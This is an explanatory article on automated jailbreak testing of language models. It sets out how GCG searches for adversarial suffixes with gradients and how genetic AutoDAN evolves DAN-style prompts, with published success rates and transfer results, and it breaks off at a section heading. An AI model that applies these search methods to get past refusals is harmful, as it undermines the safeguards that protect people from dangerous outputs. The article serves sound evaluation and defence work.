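# Automated jailbreak testing of language models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and its use as a release gate

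## Jailbreaks, refusals and how a test counts them

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. In 2023 researchers published algorithms that search for them automatically, including GCG, which uses the model's own gradients to find a suffix to add to the request; AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts; and PAIR, which uses one language model to attack another. A developer can run these searches on each new version of a model as a release gate, meaning a test that can stop or delay the release if too many searches succeed.

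### Why a model refuses, and why it sometimes does not

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next one. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write in a form equivalent to

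p(y₁…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a response that opens with an apology will probably go on as a refusal, and one that opens by agreeing will probably go on to help.

A model trained only on internet text has no strong tendency to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the untuned version's replies harmful, compared with 0% for the chat version, which Meta had put through safety training. Developers usually combine two methods to train a model to refuse. They fine-tune it on example conversations in which the right reply is a refusal, and they use reinforcement learning,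 which scores the model's own replies and makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable.

The resulting refusals are very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of the instructions, and Google's Gemma-7B opened with a single phrase on 96.7%. When Qi and colleagues forced the untuned Llama, which had no safety training, to begin each reply with an apology and a statement that it could not help, harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also started the safety-trained models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

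Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that training changes the probabilities of the first few tokens a great deal and the later ones hardly at all. Part of the cause may be the training data, since people do not naturally write examples that begin to help and then refuse. The measurements come from small models that are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way, but it relies on the 2024 result. The shallowness is probably avoidable, because Qi and colleagues made models more resistant to several attacks by training them on examples that start out harmful and turn back to a refusal.

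Detecting a harmful request and refusing it also seem to be separate processes inside a model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which a weak signal for harm appears in the middle layers and a much larger change that produces the refusal appears in the late ones. The cosine between the directions of the signal and the change never exceeds 0.10 in absolute value, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. This result comes from one model, but it is consistent with refusal being a learned habit that an input can fail to trigger.

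In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two mechanisms behind jailbreaks that researchers still use. The first is competing objectives. A developer trains the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other, for instance with a harmless-looking instruction about how the reply must begin. The second is mismatched generalization. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to understand and answer a request in an unusual encoding without having been trained to refuse in it. Attacks built on these ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts the three researchers tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of spring 2023. When they replaced the prescribed opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped complying with the prompts it had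 answered before, which is decent evidence that competing objectives explained the attack's success.

An attacker may not need a trick, only repeated attempts at the same request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests in their original wording. A language-model judge counted no successes with one reply per request, but with a hundred replies per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, it counted a success for half of the requests. So the model is likely to refuse such a request on any one try, but there is some chance it will reply differently.

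### The parts of a test

A goal is one harmful request, before anyone has applied an attack to it. The target model is the model under test. Some attacks also use an attacker model, a language model that writes or revises the prompts. The judge decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak, and it can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the attacker's task in one line:

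find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

Here G is the goal, P is the prompt and LLM(P) is the target model's response. P can be a sequence of tokens of any length, and it doesn't have to make sense to a human reader.

How an attacker can search for P depends on their access to the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a setting as white-box if the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box if the attacker can only send queries. A developer has white-box access to its own model. Members of the public using a chat service don't, but they can try a prompt on it that was found against another model, which is known as transfer.

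The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of goals for which the judge counts a success under a stated attack and number of attempts. With one response per goal it is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(qᵢ, yᵢ)

where n is the number of goals, qᵢ is a goal, yᵢ is the response, and J is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The name is a bit misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, it suggests a share of attacks, whereas researchers report a share of goals, and an attack may have had hundreds of tries at each one.

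The refusal rate is the share of responses that decline the request. It is tempting to read it as one minus the ASR, but a response can neither refuse nor help. Take an invented test with ten goals and one response to each, run on two versions of the same model:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5 | 7 |
| Harmful answers | 2 | 3 |
| Off-topic replies | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal rate | 50% | 70% |
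| One minus refusal rate | 50% | 30% |
| ASR | 20% | 30% |

Version B refuses more often than version A but also gives harmful answers more often. A gate that requires a refusal rate of at least 60% would pass B and stop A. A gate that allows an ASR of at most 20% would pass A and stop B.

Off-topic replies like A's three occur in real tests. Wei and colleagues labelled them "unclear" and gave the example of a model that explains bath bombs when asked about bombs. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 replies from Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, to requests they had translated into languages with little training data. In 31 of the replies, the model had just translated the request back into English. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts all 31 as successful attacks. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) try to fix this confusion by scoring how useful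 a response would be to the attacker.

A reply can also refuse at first and then carry out the harmful request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on such replies. Matching against a list of refusal phrases counts them as refusals, but most readers would count them as successes.

At least one developer now trains its models to give replies between refusal and full compliance. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from pure refusal training with GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues object that the older method taught a model to sort prompts by apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the wording was neutral, but refused a request for the same information when the wording sounded slightly more malicious. The newer training gives each reply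 a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product, r = h × s. A reply with s = 0 gets no reward, and an unhelpful reply gets little even if it is safe. When asked the neutral question, GPT-5 declined to give the figures but pointed to fire-safety standards and offered a planning checklist. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the definition, and comparing the two models' refusal rates would partly measure the change of style.

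### From hand-written prompts to automated search

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. For language models, this at first mostly meant people writing test prompts, which is expensive and only finds failures the writers think of. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the writing in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model generated questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive answers, or 3.7%. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to provoke offensive answers, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model had converged on one line of questioning that worked. The human-written questions used for comparison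 were themselves offensive far more often than the generated ones (36% against at most 19%), so the two approaches were probably finding different failures.

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and its users began swapping jailbreaks on social media, people still largely wrote these prompts for getting round trained refusals by hand. Attempts to automate this work had mostly given disappointing results. Zou and colleagues attribute this largely to text being made of discrete tokens, because a search can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a token outright. Their own algorithm, GCG, overcame this difficulty in July 2023, and AutoDAN and PAIR followed within months. Cheap automated attacks also helped change what people wanted from red teaming. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, red teaming traditionally produced examples of what can go wrong and now increasingly produces success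 rates, which people use to rank models and attacks.

### The standard sets of goals

A percentage needs a fixed list of goals underneath it, and three public lists recur in this research.

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, has two parts. The first is 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must get the model to output exactly. The second is 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. Most later work uses the instructions. A language model generated them, and they are repetitive. Souly and colleagues count 520 in the dataset, including 24 on how to make a bomb. Nguyen and colleagues, following the PAIR paper, use a subset of 50 without the duplicates.

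HarmBench is about the same size as AdvBench but more varied. Of its 510 behaviours, 200 are plain requests like AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 include a passage of context that the request refers to, and 110 include an image. They cover seven areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. Mazeika and colleagues added the contextual behaviours partly because a search engine can already answer many simpler requests. In a small check, one of them found answers on Google for half of 20 AdvBench behaviours and none of 20 contextual ones.

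JailbreakBench has 100 misuse behaviours, ten in each of ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. Slightly more than half are new, and the rest come from AdvBench and from the collections behind HarmBench. Its distinctive feature is a second list of 100 harmless requests, each matched to a harmful one by topic. For example, a request to outline a business model for a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used donations. A model that reaches an ASR of zero by refusing anything that mentions charity fraud will fail on the harmless list.

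### What a gate takes for granted

A release gate adds a pass mark, which is the highest ASR, or the lowest refusal rate, at which a version may be released. The developer can compute a version's score overnight and compare it with last month's. But the developer wants to know what the model will do for strangers after release. What does a model's refusal under GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR show about that?

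A test of the bare model could overstate or understate the danger. It could overstate it because a tester with the model's weights can do things that most members of the public cannot, and because a released product usually has safeguards around the model, such as input and output filters. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers layering protections across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. The test could understate the danger because the public can try methods and goals beyond the three algorithms and 100 goals tested. Perez and colleagues wrote that a search that finds no failures is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". Qi and colleagues warn that a shallowly trained model can look safe in pre-deployment testing, then produce harmful output once something makes it begin its response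 with anything other than a refusal.

Models in public use can still be jailbroken. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests the safeguards of leading models, set a minimum standard in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The standard requires only reasonable protection against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks in the areas of weapons of mass destruction, explosives and offensive cybersecurity. Several frontier models did not meet it, even though these areas include those where developers have put in the most effort.

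## GCG: searching for a suffix with the model's own gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a short string of tokens to it. The search starts from a meaningless string, usually a row of exclamation marks, and replaces one token at a time to make the model more likely to agree to the request. This is a white-box attack because the search needs the model's gradients, but the finished suffix may also work on other models. The suffix usually looks like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text can often catch it.

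### The target and the loss

A search needs a score that improves gradually, so Zou and colleagues score how probable the model makes one particular opening, which agrees and then restates the request ("Sure, here is", followed by the thing asked for). They assume that a model that begins this way will go on to help, which is reasonable given how shallow refusal was in the models Qi and colleagues measured. Scoring whether the model complied would not guide the search, because nearly every random suffix fails and all the failures would get the same score.

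They considered other targets. A complete harmful answer would tie the search to one wording when many would do. Using only the first word, "Sure", would be too loose, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that word more likely. Restating the request in the target is meant to keep the model on topic.

If x is the request, s is the suffix and t₁ to tₘ are the tokens of the target opening, the loss is

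L(s) = −log p(t₁…tₘ | x, s) = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | x, s, t₁…tⱼ₋₁)

A lower loss means a more probable opening. Suppose the target has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.95. The loss is 4.76 (using natural logarithms), and the first token accounts for 4.61 of it. If a better suffix raises the first probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.67.

Real searches have the same difficulty with the first token. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, plotted the loss of individual target tokens during GCG runs and found that the first was the hardest to optimise. They then split the search into two stages. They first searched for a suffix that produces the first token, then for one that produces the whole target. With the same total of 500 steps, this raised the success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat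 from 19.5% to 39.0% on HarmBench goals that the search had not used.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, though. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) attacked Google's Gemma-7B in *Sockpuppetting*, the model often began roughly as the attack intended and then refused.

### One step of the search

Inside the model, each token starts out as a one-hot vector: a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Text can only contain whole tokens, but the model's arithmetic works just as well on fractions. GCG can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries, as if it could add a little of one token and remove a little of another. For position i in the suffix and vocabulary token v, this gives a slope gᵢ[v], and the estimated effect of a swap is

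L(after the swap) ≈ L(now) + gᵢ[v] − gᵢ[current token]

The tokens with the most negative slopes look like the best replacements. One step then goes as follows, with the original settings in brackets.

1. Compute the loss and the gradient at every position of the suffix (20 tokens).
2. At each position, list the k tokens with the most negative slopes (k = 256).
3. Make B copies of the suffix (B = 512). In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
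4. Run the model on every copy and compute the exact loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again (500 times).

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. The gradient's estimate holds for tiny changes, but swapping one token for another is a large change, so the exact evaluation in step 4 is needed to filter out bad guesses. The published pseudocode keeps the best of the new copies even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next.

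GCG is a small modification of AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. AutoPrompt also uses the gradient to shortlist tokens and then evaluates them exactly, but it first chooses a single position and uses all of the step's evaluations there. GCG spreads the same number of evaluations over all the positions. The results below show that this change makes little difference on an easy target but a large difference on a hard one.

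It isn't clear how much the gradient contributes. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replaced the gradient-based shortlist with random tokens and kept everything else the same. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. They tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so the result may not apply to attacks on a model's refusals. But it suggests that trying hundreds of candidates and keeping the best could account for most of GCG's success.

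### What a search costs

Twenty positions with 256 candidates each give 5,120 possible swaps per step. GCG evaluates 512 of them, or a tenth. Over 500 steps that makes

512 × 500 = 256,000 evaluations per goal

and 25.6 million for a test set of 100 goals. Without a shortlist, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would allow 640,000 swaps at every step. An evaluation is cheaper than a normal query, because the model only has to score a fixed opening and doesn't write anything. It writes a response once the search is over, and the judge sees only that.

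The search is practical on small models. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis needed 18 to 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor to attack 100 goals on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, or 11 to 14 minutes per goal. Their version used shorter suffixes and stopped early when it made no progress. Hofer and colleagues attacked an agent and needed about an hour and a half per run, even with a faster processor, a smaller model and slightly fewer evaluations. Their runs probably took longer because an agent's prompt also contains tool descriptions and retrieved documents.

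### One suffix for many goals

Zou and colleagues also looked for universal suffixes, which work on whatever request comes before them. The procedure is the same except that it limits the size of each gradient, then sums the gradients and losses over 25 training goals. It starts with one goal and adds the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all the earlier ones, which worked better than starting with all 25. Each candidate needs up to 25 evaluations, so a full run takes at most 6.4 million, but the attacker can then reuse the suffix without repeating the search.

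They tested the search on Vicuna-7B and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was harder to attack. These were the results in 2023:

| Test | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: AutoPrompt | Llama-2: GCG | Llama-2: AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string, one search per string | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Compliance, one search per goal | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| Compliance, universal suffix, 25 training goals | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
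| Compliance, universal suffix, 100 held-out goals | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

In the first row, the optimised tokens made up the entire prompt, and the model had to output a given string word for word. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt was about as good as GCG at getting compliance, so GCG's advantage on that model appears only in the exact-string test.

Surprisingly, in the Llama-2 column, a suffix made for 25 goals at once succeeded on 84% of goals not used to make it, while suffixes made for one goal each succeeded on 56% of theirs. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw the same tendency on newer models and suggest that a search on a single goal overfits, finding a string that makes the target opening likely without making the model helpful. Suffixes made for one goal can still work on others. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) attached suffixes to unrelated requests on Mistral-7B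 and got a success rate of 51.3%.

### Transfer to models the attacker cannot open

To attack commercial models, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over several open models as well as over the 25 goals. The gradients only line up if the models divide text into the same tokens, so they used relatives: two sizes of Vicuna and, in one of the three runs, two sizes of another chat model called Guanaco. They then sent 388 new goals to commercial models, with these results:

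| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix from the four-model run | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble: any of the four prompts succeeds | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The results in the bottom row became famous, but they count a goal as a success if any of four different prompts worked. For PaLM-2, Google's model at the time, the researchers also checked eight responses to each prompt. Several attempts would raise the success rate somewhat even without a suffix.

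GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target, since Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations and attacks tend to transfer well between a model and others trained on its outputs. Claude 2's low figure is also hard to interpret, because its chat interface seemed to have a content filter in front of the model. Rewording the requests by hand also helped. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each goal that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked with the suffix attached. The team told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected the published examples to stop working.

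Transfer got worse when the search ran too long. In the four-model run, the loss fell steeply over the first half of the 500 steps and then flattened, while success against the commercial models rose in the first half and declined in the second. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Presumably the early steps find weaknesses that many models share, and the later ones exploit quirks that only the four source models have. An attacker who wants the suffix to transfer should therefore stop early, but can't tell when from the loss on the source models.

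Later work has examined what models may share that lets suffixes transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes are more likely to transfer if they push a model's internal activations further away from the direction associated with refusing. This largely held for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but there was no significant effect from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Wertheizer and colleagues compared how similarly different models represent harmful prompts. Within a family of models, greater similarity was strongly correlated with transfer (a rank correlation of 0.91). Between families the correlation was negative (−0.34), so this similarity can't fully explain transfer.

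In recent tests, how well suffixes transfer depends heavily on the target model. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested suffixes made on each of five open models against the other four. The suffixes succeeded on 52% to 73% of goals against Vicuna, at most 5% against Qwen2.5-7B and none against Llama-2. In Hofer and colleagues' injection tests, strings made on Qwen3-4B kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate on any commercial model was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers picked cases where the attack had worked on the source model, so if anything, these rates overstate how well it transfers. All three commercial models date from 2025, and these results don't suggest that a GCG string from a small open model is much of a threat to their successors.

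However, a developer running GCG on its own model doesn't need suffixes to transfer from another model. It learns how well its model resists an attacker who also has the weights.

### One attack, one model, many success rates

Llama-2-7B-Chat has been a standard target since 2023, so many papers have measured GCG against it, with widely varying results. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list published success rates on AdvBench of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%, and think the randomness of the search is the likely reason for the differences.

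Randomness probably explains only a small part of this. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated GCG ten times with different random seeds on several models, and the standard deviation of the AdvBench success rate was between 2 and 5 percentage points. The success rate of a universal suffix could vary more because it depends on a single string, but a gap of 64 points must have other causes.

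The reported success rates differ partly because they measure different things. The 88% is for a universal suffix on the 25 goals used to build it, or 22 successes. The same paper reports 56% when each goal gets its own search, and two newer measurements are not far from that. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports 52% for standard GCG, and Eddoubi and colleagues report 40% with GPT-4 as the judge. Liu and colleagues' 19.5% baseline is also for a universal suffix, but it was measured on HarmBench's goals with HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

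The choice of judge can change GCG's measured success rate by tens of percentage points, even when the attack is the same. Tan and colleagues measured rates of 93.3% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 68.7% on Llama-3.2-1B when they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success. The rates fell to 62.6% and 39.9% when they used GPT-4o to judge whether the responses were harmful.

GCG's results also depend on the implementation. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran their own version on Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it did about as well as sending the requests with no attack. Their code stopped after 100 steps without improvement, which they say may have prevented some successes. They also point to the wide variation in published estimates and say developers have probably trained newer models to resist such a well-known attack. They note that their result is at the low end of the published range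 and warn against treating it as the most GCG can do.

That warning matters because their version also differed from the original in other ways. It used 10 suffix tokens instead of 20 and drew replacements from 2,048 candidates per position instead of 256. For universal suffixes, it optimised for all 25 goals from the start, which Zou and colleagues had found less effective than adding them gradually.

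They also discovered by accident how much the wording of the target opening matters. In a variant that lengthens the suffix one token at a time, the usual opening produced one success in 100 goals on Qwen3-8B, while a differently worded one produced 57. The low result probably came from a failed optimisation, so the true effect of the wording may be smaller. But none of their three models naturally begins an answer with "Sure", even to a harmless question, so the standard target directs the search towards an opening that those models rarely write.

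### GCG on newer models

Three sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026 ran separate GCG searches for AdvBench goals on a range of open models:

| Experiment | Judge | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B 94%, Vicuna-7B 91%, Qwen2.5-7B 45%, Llama-2-7B 40%, DeepSeek-7B 11% |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-0.5B 62.6%, Llama-3.2-1B 39.9%, GPT-OSS-20B 4.0% |
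| Wertheizer and colleagues | Rules plus a trained classifier | Mistral-7B 77%, Vicuna-7B 5%, Llama-3-8B 5%, Qwen-1.5-14B 3%, Phi-3-medium-14B 1% |

Newer and larger models probably resist GCG somewhat better, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds less often as models grow, and suggest that larger models are harder to optimise against. But their three models come from three developers, so they differ in safety training as well as size. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, also reasons before it answers. Each search ran for only 200 steps of 100 candidates, and those 20,000 evaluations are less than a twelfth of the original budget. The same attack on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 12.3% of the time on a set of harmful coding requests, three times the AdvBench rate.

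The third row has a more serious problem. Wertheizer and colleagues attribute Llama-3-8B's 5% to Meta's safety training, not to an artefact of their evaluation. Yet they also report 5% for Vicuna. Zou and colleagues got 99% on Vicuna with the same suffix length, number of steps and number of candidates, and Eddoubi and colleagues recently got 91%. Vicuna can't have become safer in the meantime. The judge Wertheizer and colleagues used may explain part of the gap, since it counts garbled and repetitive replies as failures.

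A second experiment in the same paper also points to the attack code. To test a defence they had designed, Wertheizer and colleagues switched to another implementation of GCG, again with the original settings. The defence cut the success rate by 32 percentage points on both Vicuna and Qwen-1.5-14B, so the undefended rates must have been at least 32%, compared with 5% and 3% in the table. On Llama-3-8B the defence made no difference, as one would expect if GCG hardly worked on that model even without it. Llama-3-8B may therefore really be resistant, but the low figures for Vicuna and Qwen are weak evidence of how resistant those models are.

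Universal suffixes can also fail by getting the model to comply with something other than the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes suffixes built on 25 goals for three models. On Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, the replies were about Marvel characters or fitness tips, and their average harmfulness was below 0.05 on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Restating the request in the target is supposed to prevent a similar failure. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average for held-out goals was 0.28. That isn't a success rate, but it is hard to reconcile with the near-zero effect that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found on the same model.

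Many people run models in quantised form, with the weights rounded to save memory. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) suggests that GCG becomes much weaker against such models, possibly because rounding makes the gradients less accurate. If so, a tester who quantises a large model to fit it on the available hardware could get a low attack success rate because the attack was weakened rather than because the model is robust.

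Simple changes can also improve standard GCG. Eddoubi and colleagues put the optimised tokens before the request instead of after it, which raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 45% to 60% but lowered it on Mistral from 94% to 71%. *SlotGCG* also inserts tokens at other positions in the prompt, which raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 52% to 80%. In *Claudini* (2026), which is mainly about attack algorithms found by automated research, tuning GCG's settings alone lowered its average score across five models from 4.43 to 3.26, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

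A high GCG success rate on a new model is fairly informative if the judge is sound, because the search found prompts that work. A low rate could mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor. An easy precaution is to run the same code and judge on Vicuna first. If GCG doesn't succeed on most goals there, its failure on the new model is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

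## AutoDAN: evolving readable prompts

Two unrelated jailbreak attacks share the name AutoDAN. Both produce readable prompts automatically and are named after "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a family of hand-written prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) take a hand-written prompt and improve it with a genetic algorithm. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) build a prompt from scratch, one token at a time, using the model's gradients. A later method, AutoDAN-Turbo, uses language models to collect and reuse jailbreak strategies.

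| | Starting point | Search | Access to the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic AutoDAN | A hand-written jailbreak prompt | Recombines sentences and swaps words | Probabilities of chosen tokens |
| Gradient-based AutoDAN | An empty suffix | Adds one token at a time | Weights and gradients |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | An empty library of strategies | Language models write prompts and record what helped | Replies only |

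In a test report, "AutoDAN" usually means the genetic version, because HarmBench's code includes it and many testers run that code. The report should still specify the version, since the three methods need different access and get different results. A citation to "AutoDAN, 2024" is ambiguous because both original papers appeared at conferences that year, Liu and colleagues at ICLR and Zhu and colleagues at COLM. *CRaFT* (2026) is a good example. It cites the genetic paper and gives the implementation (HarmBench's), the population size (16), the number of steps (100) and the model that rewrites the prompts.

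### How the genetic version works

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and combines the better ones into a new generation. In AutoDAN, each candidate is a prompt of several sentences that is sent with the harmful request. Liu and colleagues start with one DAN-style prompt and have GPT-4 rewrite it at the same length to produce the rest of the population. The original prompt has already worked on some model, so the search starts much closer to a working jailbreak than it would from random text.

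The fitness of a prompt J is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, which is the log-probability of an affirmative opening t₁…tₘ to the request q:

S(J) = log p(t₁…tₘ | J, q)

A new generation then comes about as follows, with the published settings in brackets.

1. Score every prompt in the population.
2. Copy the best ones into the next generation unchanged, which is called elitism (the top 10%).
3. Fill the remaining places with parents drawn at random, where prompt i has probability e^S(Jᵢ) / Σⱼ e^S(Jⱼ).
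4. Pair up the parents and let some pairs exchange sentences (probability 0.5). The algorithm cuts both prompts at several sentence boundaries (up to five) and decides at random which child gets which stretch.
5. Have a language model rewrite an occasional child, as a mutation (probability 0.01).

The formula in step 3 is a softmax. Since S is a log-probability, e^S is the probability of the opening, so a prompt that makes the opening twice as probable is twice as likely to become a parent. Because of elitism, this stage never discards the best prompts, whereas a step of GCG can.

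Exchanging whole sentences leaves most of the wording unchanged, and Liu and colleagues found that the loss stalled when the algorithm did nothing else. Their full version therefore also searches over words. It scores each word, except common words and proper nouns, by averaging the fitness of the prompts that contain it, then averages the result with the word's score from the previous round. This second step, which they call momentum, limits the effect of one unusual round. For example, a word that appears in two prompts with fitness −2 and −4 has an average of −3, and if its previous score was −5, its new score is −4. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring words and uses them to replace near-synonyms in other prompts. It runs five rounds of word search for every round of sentence exchange.

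The swaps are random, and the published pseudocode sets the probability of each one to the word's score divided by the total score of its synonyms. But fitness is never positive, so the rule as written favours the worse words. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper has to shift the scores first, which is another reason for a report to name the implementation it used.

The search ends when the model's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or after 100 iterations. An off-topic reply that contains none of these phrases therefore ends the search, and a stricter judge would then record a failure on a goal where more searching might have succeeded.

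AutoDAN doesn't use gradients, but it needs the probability that the target model gives to a fixed opening of its reply. A chat service that returns only text doesn't supply that probability, so an outsider can use AutoDAN against a closed model only by transferring prompts from an open one. Researchers classify the method differently. Liu and colleagues describe their tests as white-box, *CRaFT* uses "gray-box", and *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method as black-box.

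### The original results

Liu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of AdvBench's 520 goals on three open models and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt, unchanged | 34.2% | 36.2% | 2.3% |
| GCG, up to 1,000 steps | 97.1% | 98.1% | 45.4% |
| AutoDAN, sentence exchange only | 97.3% | 98.3% | 56.2% |
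| AutoDAN, full version | 97.7% | 98.5% | 60.8% |

Only the Llama-2 results distinguish the attacks, because the other two models are vulnerable to all the automated ones. AutoDAN was also slightly faster on Llama-2, taking about 12 minutes per goal compared with 15 for GCG on the same processor.

The prompts transferred much better than GCG's suffixes. Those made on Vicuna succeeded on 70.6% of goals against Guanaco, compared with 11.9% for GCG. Liu and colleagues suggest that searching over words and sentences overfits less than following the gradients of individual tokens. This is plausible, but part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, because the hand-written prompt already worked on 36.2% of goals against Guanaco before any search. Against Llama-2, where the hand-written prompt had almost no effect, AutoDAN's prompts from Vicuna succeeded only about 6% of the time.

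The same pattern appeared with OpenAI's models. Prompts made on Llama-2 succeeded on 65.8% of goals against a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and on fewer than 1% against the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Liu and colleagues say their main aim was white-box testing, and the GPT-4 result supports using the method for that purpose.

The AutoDAN paper also measured what each part of the algorithm contributed on Llama-2 by adding the parts one at a time. A basic genetic search that started from an ordinary instruction to answer all queries had a success rate of 27.3%. Starting from the DAN prompt instead raised this to 41.5%, using a language model to vary the prompts raised it to 56.2%, and adding the search over words raised it to 60.8%. The language model's contribution probably came mostly from the initial population, since it later rewrites only 1% of child prompts. In a separate test on 100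 goals, replacing GPT-4's initial variants with simple synonym swaps lowered the success rate from 51% to 33%.

So a good part of the result depends on the starting prompt. That could be a problem for a developer who runs the attack on every new version. If the developer has trained the model to refuse that particular DAN prompt, the search starts in a worse place, and a low success rate may be weak evidence that the model resists other kinds of prompts.

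### What the search adds, and what a system prompt takes away

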